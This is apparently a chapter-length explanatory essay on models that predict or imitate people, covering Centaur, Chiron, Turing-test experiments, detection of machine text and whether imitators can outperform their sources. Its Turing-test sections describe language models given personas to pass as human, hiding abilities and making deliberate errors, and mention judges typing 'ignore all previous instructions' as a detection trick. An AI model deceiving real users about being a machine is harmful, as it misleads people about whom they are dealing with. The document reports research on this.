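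A study that separated all these causes would ask people every question at least twice and have each twin give probabilities instead of a single answer. It would give some twins the record of a different person with the same demographics, to check whether the twins were using the individual details. It would also ask two groups to predict the participants' answers: their spouses, and strangers who had read the same records as the twins. If the spouses did much better than the strangers, the records would be missing something important, and if the strangers did much better than the twins, the models would be failing to use information in the records.

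## Models trained on records of human behaviour, and whether prediction is understanding

Most digital twins are not specially trained to predict people, although Park and colleagues found that such training helps. Two larger projects, Centaur and Chiron, train language models on what many thousands of people did in experiments and questionnaires. Both predict people better than models without this training. Centaur has also revived an old dispute in psychology about whether a model that predicts behaviour also explains it.

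### How Centaur learned

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They converted every experiment into text, so that each participant's session reads as a story in the second person. In one experiment, you plant trees in two gardens and have to find out which kinds grow well in each. The text gives the instructions, then describes each tree, the key you pressed and the points you got.

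Training minimised log loss only on the participants' choices. The model's input also included the instructions and the points, but the loss did not count predictions of them. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens for every choice, so without this restriction most of the training would have gone into predicting what experimenters write.

The team left Llama's own parameters as they were. Each layer of Llama multiplies its input **X** by large matrices, and for each such matrix **W** the method adds two thin ones:

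**Y** = **XW** + α**XL**₁**L**₂.

Training adjusts only **L**₁ and **L**₂, and α scales their effect. If **W** has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. **L**₁ then has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and **L**₂ has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, so together they contain only 131,072 numbers. Across the whole model, the added parameters equalled 0.15% of Llama's parameters. The method, called QLoRA, also compresses the frozen parameters, so all the training could run on a single graphics chip in about five days.

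### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 models from psychology and statistics, each designed for a particular kind of task, such as choosing between gambles. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average log loss per response.

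| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

If the loss of 0.44 is in natural logarithms, as is usual, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them.

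The two-step task is the familiar task with a new story. In the usual version, you choose one of two spaceships, each of which normally flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other, and then look for treasure where you land. Suppose a ship takes you to the wrong planet and you find treasure there. If you simply repeat whatever paid off, you will take the same ship again, but if you consider where the ships usually go, you will take the other one. Centaur had seen the spaceships in training, but the test used magic carpets. Psych-101 included slot-machine games with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Logical reasoning was the only entirely new domain.

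The comparison with the cognitive models is a little unfair, because each of them had a single set of parameters for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur's input includes all of a participant's earlier choices, so it can adjust its predictions to suit a cautious or impulsive person. This may explain some of its lead over the cognitive models, but it can't explain its lead over Llama, which had the same input.

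In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the work, said Centaur was the first model to do all these types of tasks "just like a human subject". Most of Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well but deny that it is like a human subject.

### Predicting a choice and making one

Suppose a player has 100 turns on two slot machines, and the better machine changes halfway through. The player uses the first machine for 53 turns, notices the change, and uses the second for the other 47. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a program that used this rule to play the game would never switch machines.

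In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to explain why they had Centaur continue from its own choices instead of a person's. In a game where the first machine paid out 80% of the time for 50 turns and 20% afterwards, Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. But when the models made their own choices, Llama switched machines more convincingly. In some runs Centaur stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The learner was a simple program, but people also switch within several turns of such a change.

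The team got a similar result with the horizon task, which is in Psych-101. Players first make four choices that the experimenter dictates, then either one or six of their own. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. The task was designed to measure this difference, and Centaur's choices didn't show it.

Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task. In their simulations, Centaur scored about as many points as people did (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8) and explored about as much. Both reports could be right, since a model can explore the right amount overall without exploring more when it has longer to benefit from what it finds. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's behaviour in the two-step task varied between runs as it does between people. In some runs it only repeated choices that had been rewarded, in some it planned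 ahead, and in others it did a mixture of both.

Centaur failed most clearly on a task outside Psych-101, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must infer a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. A model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur made its own choices, it made far more errors than people, both by keeping to an old rule and by losing track of the right one. Its success on the tasks with carpets and slot machines therefore doesn't guarantee that it will succeed on other new tasks.

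### Habits, instructions and 256 digits

People have habits that have little to do with the task they are doing. If someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a predictor that uses only this habit has a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat those models when the researchers left the task out of its input, and did worse than them on some other tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

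In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) made three changes to the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four. It beat them on all four when they deleted only the instructions, and again when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

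The order to answer J is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the text still described a participant who had repeatedly pressed other keys despite the order, and a good predictor should expect that to continue. Deleting the instructions is not decisive either, because the remaining text includes how many points each choice earned, which reveals much of the task. The result with only key presses is stronger evidence, because it shows that on some tasks Centaur could beat the standard models without any information about what the person was deciding.

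Even so, Centaur did significantly better with the full text than with any of the altered versions, so it does use the rest of the text. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the broader programme was "not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted. People also do have habits of repeating or alternating, and a cognitive model that leaves them out is incomplete.

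Jeffrey Bowers (2025) tested Centaur on tasks no person could do. The original study had included digit span, a test of how long a list of numbers someone can repeat. Bowers reported that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, and that it could respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to. Centaur can look up the digits in its input, so its digit span result reflects the same excess of memory that makes large models poor stand-ins for readers.

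Other language models also differ from people on this test, sometimes doing better and sometimes worse. In *CogBattery* (2026), models got 75% right on lists of nine digits and people got 33%. But when the task was to repeat three digits backwards, people got 96% and the models got 61%.

Psych-101 presumably contains no lists of anything like 256 digits, so training never penalised Centaur for predicting that a person could recall one. A theory that gives human memory a limited capacity predicts that people will fail, without needing an example. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues, as one of its main criticisms, that simple changes to an experiment can lead the model to wildly implausible behaviour because nothing in it corresponds to the basic limits of human cognition.

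### Behaviour without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur is a model of behaviour and not of cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism by which people remember or decide. Any serious theory of memory rules out memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, or people remembering long lists better than short ones. If people did behave that way, a model like Centaur could learn to predict it just as well. As with reading times, a good fit from such a flexible method is weak evidence about how the mind works.

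They also object that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. This objection is weaker because training adjusted only 0.15% of the parameters, or about ten per choice, and the main test used people whose choices were not in the training data. Their point about the experiments is better. In a go/no-go task, people see signals on a screen and must quickly press a key for some and hold back for others, while Centaur reads a written account. Nobody has given people the written version, so the comparison is between people and a model doing different tasks.

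The same team (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) develops this into an argument against Centaur's generality in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They imagine a demon that can write a complete description of any task, including the procedure used to carry it out. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments and finds that the two tasks in every pair are identical, because each time the model reads the start of a story about somebody in an experiment and supplies the next token.

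This follows almost directly from counting the procedure as part of the task. By this definition, a person who read the 160 transcripts and guessed what each participant did next would also be doing only one task, although they would need to know something about gambling, memory and trees. But the demon is right that Centaur isn't a participant. Yudkowsky also distinguished predicting a person from being one, and thought the difference made the predictor's task harder. Orr and colleagues use the distinction to argue that success at predicting a person reveals little about the task that person is doing.

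Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from human-like output that a system works as people do. They found that language models given a description of the two-step task, but no training on it, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Binz and colleagues had also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain scans of people doing this task better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues obtained high agreement with brain scans from models without Centaur's special training. Such agreement may only show that the model and the person were dealing with the same task. This evidence covers only one task, compared with Centaur's 160, but Binz and colleagues had relied on that task for their claims about both behaviour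 and the brain.

### Using a predictor to find an explanation

Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings but had no response by publication. The team's original paper does answer part of the criticism. It calls Centaur a first step and leaves turning the model into a theory of cognition to later research. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that this is more modest than the claim in an earlier draft. The Centaur paper also includes a case study of how a model with no theory could help someone find one.

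Binz and colleagues used an experiment in which people choose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, rated it well. They had DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, read the records and suggest how people decide. One suggestion was that people choose the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The team turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a model's log loss with a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7, which was better than the three in the original study but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

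The team then looked at the ten responses where Centaur's predictions were furthest ahead of the rule's. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B. Counting ratings favours B by 2 to 1. Giving the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 favours A by 1 to 0.75. The suggested rule always favours B here, because there is no tie to break. A weighted average of the two methods can favour either product. With nine-tenths of the weight on reliability, A wins by 1 to 0.875. A formula of this kind, which a psychologist can read, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

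A theory's log loss doesn't show whether the remaining error is noise or something the theory has missed. If a black box has a lower loss, some of the theory's error was avoidable, and the black box's predictions show which responses to examine. Centaur's predictions helped with explanation here even though nobody knew how Centaur made them. The new formula still needs testing on other people, because the team designed it after looking at responses from the same participants they scored it on.

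### Chiron's three goals

Ye and colleagues trained Chiron, the model that estimated the effects of experiments so much better than the frontier models, from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They used the same kind of thin added matrices as Centaur's authors, but gave the model three goals at once:

- **Measuring traits.** Chiron reads what someone has written or answered and scores the person on 109 characteristics, such as anxiety or curiosity. It computes the scores directly from its internal state instead of writing them out.
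- **Predicting individuals.** Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron predicts answers that the researchers have withheld.
- **Matching populations.** Given an experiment, Chiron produces answers that should vary as a group of participants' answers do.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses, with a weight of 8 on measurement and 1 on each of the others. Chiron's trait scores had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's descriptions of themselves, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models. The team tested individual prediction on 29 kinds of records, mostly questionnaires. Chiron correctly predicted 50.4% of the withheld answers, averaged over all 29, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

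Chiron's lead over other models depends heavily on whether it was trained to predict the same kind of record. On the 25 kinds included in prediction training, it scored 52.2% on new people or new records, and the best other model scored 42.5%. On the four kinds left out, Chiron scored 39.1% and the best other model 37.0%, so its lead fell from about ten points to about two. Three of those four were still partly familiar, because Chiron had learned to measure traits from other people's answers to the same questionnaires. Only the fourth, a personality survey called SAPA-2022, was absent from all its training.

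Much of the training material is synthetic. A language model wrote the 15,250 short first-person narratives used for measurement, and a program generated 10,900 sets of questionnaire answers. Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues took answers from language models and edited them until their averages and spreads matched the published ones. The 23,191 "respondents" in this part of the training therefore match human groups in aggregate, but none is a real person. The tests are closer to real life, since most of the withheld answers came from real people and the 15 test experiments have published human results. For blogs, however, a language model wrote the questions and picked out the correct answers.

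On those experiments, Chiron made much smaller errors in effect size than the other models, but it labelled fewer effects significant and so missed more of those the original studies had found. It identified 20 of them, while the other models identified 29 to 31, partly because they labelled nearly everything significant, which works well when most published results are positive.

### Practice at predicting people, and general ability

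Qwen, the base model for Chiron, got 38.2% right on the same individual prediction tests, and training on behaviour raised its score by twelve points. The frontier models, which are much more capable in general, scored one to four points above the original Qwen. Similarly, adjusting a number of parameters equal to a tiny fraction of Llama's size was enough for Centaur to beat models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A system can evidently get much better at predicting people without getting much more intelligent, and greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring the skill.

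The separation is only partial, because both projects started from models that had already learned a great deal about language and people. Binz and colleagues also trained Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It did well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable than Centaur on unfamiliar ones, so a capable base model seems to matter most for unfamiliar experiments. Across Psych-101 as a whole, models trained with more computation predict choices better, though not in every experiment.

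Some of what Chiron learned in training may also be information rather than skill. For many of its questionnaires, it trained on the answers of 12,000 people, so it could learn how common each answer is and which answers go together. The frontier models were not given this data. One could estimate how much of Chiron's lead comes from this information by giving the frontier models the same statistics, or by testing how well a simple statistical method does with the same 12,000 people's answers. The results on the two-step task suggest that a general model with the right information can sometimes catch up.

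Both models mostly predicted choices from a short list rather than speech. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out free text, partly because choices are easier to score, and name open-ended dialogue as a next step. The format probably makes general ability look less important than it is. Predicting whether a chemist will rate herself as "very organised" takes knowledge of people and questionnaires, while predicting the next sentence of her paper also takes knowledge of chemistry.

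## Passing for a person in conversation

Centaur and Chiron have to predict what particular people chose. Passing for a person is a looser standard, because any reply that a person might have given is good enough. Researchers mostly test this in conversation, where a judge can bring up any topic and the program has to keep responding.

### Turing's game

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game. A man and a woman sit in another room and type answers to an interrogator's questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

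Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast, not the pass mark for the test.

Turing thought conversation was a good test because questions can cover almost any human activity and the interrogator can follow up on the answers. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it by heart. In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day. The author answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. It is hard to see how anyone could prepare for such questions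 without understanding the poem.

But a machine imitating a person can decline any task that is too hard for it, as long as it doesn't do so suspiciously often. When Turing's imaginary interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying that it never could write poetry. Yudkowsky's predictor doesn't have this option, because it would have to work out whether this particular witness would decline.

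### A machine with ready-made replies

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that a machine could pass for a person without any intelligence. Suppose a large team lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. It does the same for each later sentence, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far.

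This machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block himself raised the objection that the machine's list of conversations would be too long to store. By his rough count, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, so the list would have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

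The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepted this as a point about definitions but argued that it makes no practical difference. The store has to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a judge can defeat it by talking for slightly longer. Shieber estimated that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits and raised this to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. Since *n* bits of conversation can take 2ⁿ forms, a store of that size runs out after about

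log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 664 bits.

At Shannon's rate of roughly one bit per letter, that is less than a minute of ordinary speech.

The same rule applies to real language models. Llama-3.1-405B's 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. A lookup table of that size would cover only 43 bits of conversation, or eight or nine words. So a model that chats sensibly for several minutes can't be looking up whole conversations, although it may well reuse memorised pieces.

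Real judges are more predictable than the one Shieber assumed in his calculation, who might type anything. In the best-known recent experiment, a typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge. If each of those four belonged to one of a thousand familiar kinds, a store would need only 10¹² conversations, which would fit in a data centre. However, sorting freely worded messages into a thousand kinds would take some skill with language. Block also suggested that a modest store combined with a few of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, because people in a long test would also misread questions, ramble and complain.

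### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the experiment with eight-message conversations and reported it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. A judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. All participants took turns as the judge and as the person to be identified.

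Some models received only a minimal instruction, which told them they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human. It also gave them the rules and some recent news. Others also received an instruction to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human. The last column comes from a second experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, in which GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had retired the older model.

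| Program | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on how easily the judges were fooled, since a program can succeed by imitating people well or because the judges are credulous. The judges correctly identified ELIZA as a program more than three-quarters of the time, so they weren't just guessing. Some who thought it was human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

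At the bottom of the table, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than a set of substitution rules from the 1960s, even though it could write essays and computer programs. Its poor result was evidently due to something other than a lack of general ability.

A perfect imitation would be judged human half the time, but GPT-4.5 was judged human in 73% of its games. Someone who reversed every verdict would therefore have been right 73% of the time. The judges were detecting a real difference between the model and the people, but they took it as a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen explain that a judge compares each witness with their own idea of a person, and a program can fit that idea better than many people do. Similarly, several language models scored as more typical than real people in the economic games.

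The judges' background mattered too. Online workers picked Llama with a persona as the human in 65% of games, but students did so in only 45%. The students were talking to fellow students and could ask about places to eat on campus. They still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### What the judges went by

Turing imagined interrogators asking about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typing error, or how smoothly the conversation went.

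Judges were worst at telling people from models when they asked about the weather or human experiences. People have written a lot about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so a model has many examples to draw on. Judges did best when they typed something odd, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried these tricks, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tricks helped or whether better judges happened to use them.

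Not knowing something was another good sign that a witness was human. Turing had predicted that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, so he wrote that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, then gives 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

To pass for a person, a language model has to hide most of what it can do, because it has read far more than anyone has. Digital twins, which imitate particular people, have the same problem when they answer questions about companies' fees too well. The problem is much easier for a model posing as an anonymous person, because it can be ignorant of anything as long as that seems natural, whereas a twin has to be ignorant of whatever the person it imitates doesn't know. Telling the model to act like a casual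 young person who writes briefly solves most of the problem, without any study of what real people know.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's conclusion from the difference the persona made: models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". A later experiment in Finland suggests that this apparent weakness was partly due to how the researchers asked. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described the test to ChatGPT 5.2 and had it write its own persona, as a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The prompt called for incomplete sentences, forgotten details, evasive answers at times, and no lists or constant friendly validation. These instructions fairly describe how a person differs from an assistant in a chat. The team did not test the model without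 the prompt, so it is unknown how much the prompt helped.

### A Finnish test, and longer conversations

Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail. Training text contains much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. In earlier games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

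Each of 36 judges sent questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and saw both answers together. 17 judges were right about which was the person, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Their score (the share right minus the share wrong) was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. A score of 0.36 would mean that judges were right more than twice as often as they were wrong. With so few judges, the result is therefore also consistent with a modest real ability to tell the two apart. The model was also helped by being told how long the person's answer was, so that it could match the length.

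The judges' worst mistake was to treat colloquial language as a sign of a human author. They gave this reason in 23 of their 178 judgements on single questions, and only 2 of the 23 were correct. When people imitate members of another group, small slips in language usually give them away. Looking for such slips works on people, but the judges used this method on a program whose command of slang they had underestimated. Judgements based on what language models can and can't do were right more often than wrong.

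The Finnish games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes but included only about five questions each, since the participants were also answering someone else's questions. Jones and Bergen's longer games had about 22 messages each. The extra time made the judges better at spotting ELIZA but didn't help them against the language models. They were right only 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against Llama. So models can keep up a character for at least a quarter of an hour of chat, but neither experiment shows whether a model could do it for weeks with someone who remembers what it said.

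### Errors that compound

There is a theoretical reason to expect long imitations to break down. The chess commentary in which a captured queen is still on the board was an illustration of an argument by Yann LeCun, which he has also put as a formula. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the text off course, and nothing ever brings it back, then the probability that *n* tokens are all fine is

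(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token text will be free of errors 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token text about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formula is correct, but its result depends mostly on the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose instead that once the text has gone wrong, each further token has a 20% chance of putting it right. The share of time the text is off course then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. The error rate also need not be the same everywhere, since many tokens are nearly certain and many others have several acceptable alternatives.

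Training can also teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that when a program learns only from an expert's example, the number of mistakes it makes can grow with the square of the task's length, because one mistake may lead to situations the expert never got into. In later work with Geoffrey Gordon, they had the program act during training while the expert showed what to do in the situations it reached. Under suitable conditions, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the task's length. Post-training with rewards gives language models similar practice in continuing from their own text, although a reward is much less specific than an expert's demonstration.

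In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan distinguished two kinds of failure. The first is the one LeCun's argument concerns, where a model that predicts well may still make mistakes when it continues from its own output. The second is that ordinary training can fail to produce a good predictor.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's example is a map in the shape of a star, with several roads leading out from the centre. The model gets a jumbled list of the links between towns and must write the route from the centre to a town at the end of one road. Only the first step is hard, because the way to find it is to trace the road back from the destination. After that, each town has only one possible successor. During training the model always sees the correct first step before it predicts the second, so it learns to read the later steps off the list and learns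 almost nothing about tracing the road back. In the tests, models trained this way chose the first step at random, so with five roads they were right 20% of the time. When the models were trained to write the route backwards, the task became easy.

As with the products and primes, the difficulty depends on the order of the text, but here the computation is simple and training still fails to teach it. A model could avoid the problem if it had room to explore one path, notice the dead end and try another. It would need to have learned to check its work, which training on the model's own attempts can reward.

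How much compounding errors matter depends on what the model is writing. AI systems have produced long mathematical proofs, which would be practically impossible if small errors always accumulated, although a program often checks the steps. Errors matter less in a conversation than in a proof. If a witness gives two different accounts of its weekend, a judge may find that careless or evasive, as people sometimes are. The persona that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for itself included an instruction to be a little inconsistent on purpose.

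### Telling model text from human text

In principle, more text should always help a judge. Take the wavering speaker, who says *yes* 70% of the time, and the machine that imitates this speaker at a temperature of 0.5. If *q* stands for the machine's probabilities and *p* for the speaker's, each answer from the machine gives an ideal judge

D(*q*‖*p*) ≈ 0.19 bits

of evidence on average. That is nearly worthless for one answer, but 53 answers give about 10 bits, enough to turn even odds into a thousand to one. The ideal judge has to know both sets of probabilities, though. People who don't know how a model's writing differs from a person's can read for a long time without gaining much, which would explain why fifteen minutes helped so little.

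Judges seem to gain some of that knowledge through practice. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran an early two-party test, where a judge talks to a single witness. Judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. Their later experiments found no consistent benefit from such knowledge. But judges can know about chatbots without having learned to spot them, and Jones and Bergen still want tests with expert judges and with practice in which judges are told the right answers.

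In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer ran something close to an expert test, but with articles instead of conversations. They asked people to sort 300 articles into human-written and AI-written ones. Participants who rarely used language models did little better than chance. The majority vote of five participants who often used them for writing was right on all but one article, even though some of the articles had been reworded to avoid detection. This result may not carry over to chat, because an article gives a reader far more evidence than a few lines of conversation, and assistants writing articles have recognisable habits that a persona might suppress.

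Classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text can also do very well. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared several in 2025, and the best, made by the company Pangram, had error rates near zero across different models and types of text. Earlier detectors were much worse. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven of them wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written.

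A general-purpose chatbot has no special training in telling AI from people, and it may make a poor judge. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges alongside 1,916 human ones on conversations, captions, word associations and tasks involving images. By contrast, simple AI judges did better than the people in the first version of that study, from 2022. Evidently the differences are often detectable, and a judge trained to look for them has a large advantage.

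Results also vary with the kind of material. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people picked out the real online group discussion 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify. In speech, a system has to get timing and intonation right as well as words. In an experiment from early 2026, reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took people speaking English for human 87% of the time, but took no system for human more than 38% of the time.

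### How much ability it takes

Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks alone can't explain why their models passed, because in a three-party game a program must seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. They are partly right, since ELIZA can't compete with a person, and a program that couldn't follow a conversation or answer an unexpected question would soon lose. But with the right instruction, Llama-3.1-405B, a model from 2024, was already good enough to pass. GPT-5 did worse in fifteen-minute games than the older GPT-4.5 did in five-minute ones, though different people took part. Beyond some level of fluency and common sense, greater general ability doesn't seem to help much.

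The subject of conversation can make the test harder to pass. In a test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, a language model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A stranger making small talk would probably not have noticed. The test is therefore much harder when the judge can choose the subject and belongs to the group the program is imitating than when the judge only asks about the witness's day.

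Passing for a person is the loosest standard only because ordinary judges are easy to satisfy. An ideal judge with unlimited time would detect any program whose probabilities of saying different things had a lasting difference from those of every possible human speaker. To satisfy that judge, the program would have to talk exactly as some person might, mistakes included, though it wouldn't matter which person.

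## Whether a model trained on human output can exceed the people it learned from

In theory, training a model to predict text doesn't limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, and models have long been better than people at guessing the next word. But most people who ask whether a model can exceed humans are thinking of other abilities, such as playing chess or doing physics. To test these, researchers train a model on the output of real or simulated people whose abilities they know, and check whether it does better than all of them.

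A model might exceed the people it learned from in three main ways. It could average out mistakes that people make independently, combine knowledge that no one person holds, or come to understand the process behind the text better than its writers did.

### A vote among 101 players

Suppose that 101 chess players consider the same position, and each independently has a 60% chance of finding the best move. The probability that a majority finds it is

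Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.979,

where *k* runs from 51 to 101 and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* players out of 101. The group is right about 98% of the time, although none of its members does better than 60%.

A majority vote beats the individual players only if they make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same flawed book, they might all find the best move in 60% of positions and make the same mistake in the rest. The majority would then be right 60% of the time, just like each player. In an intermediate case, each player has a 70% chance of finding the best move in four-fifths of positions but only a 20% chance in the others, where nearly everyone else picks the same tempting mistake. Each player is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote is right only about 80% of the time. Adding more players won't help, because most of them will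 still pick the tempting mistake in those positions.

A model trained on all these players' moves learns to give the best move a probability of 0.6. If it samples its moves from these probabilities, it plays no better than a typical player. But at a low temperature it favours the most common move, much as a vote does. With two candidate moves, a temperature of 0.1 raises the best move's probability from 0.6 to about 0.98. The model then plays better than the people it learned from but imitates them less accurately.

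The online essay *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* makes this argument for language models in general. It cites a 1906 fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The essay concludes that a model is limited by the combined wisdom of the crowd, not by that of its individual members. One commenter objected that errors in human reasoning might come mostly from shared bias, which averaging can't remove. Another suggested that an author's departures from the most likely word may be creativity rather than noise. Averaging helps when people's answers scatter around a correct one, but when someone is writing an essay, there is no single correct next sentence.

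### Chess models trained on weak players

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on real games from the chess site Lichess. The team trained three 50-million-parameter networks on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The networks learned to predict each game as a string of characters, without being given a board, the rules or any reward for winning. The team then estimated the networks' ratings from games against the chess program Stockfish.

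The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. By the usual formula, a player rated 1,500 should score about 95% against one rated 1,000.

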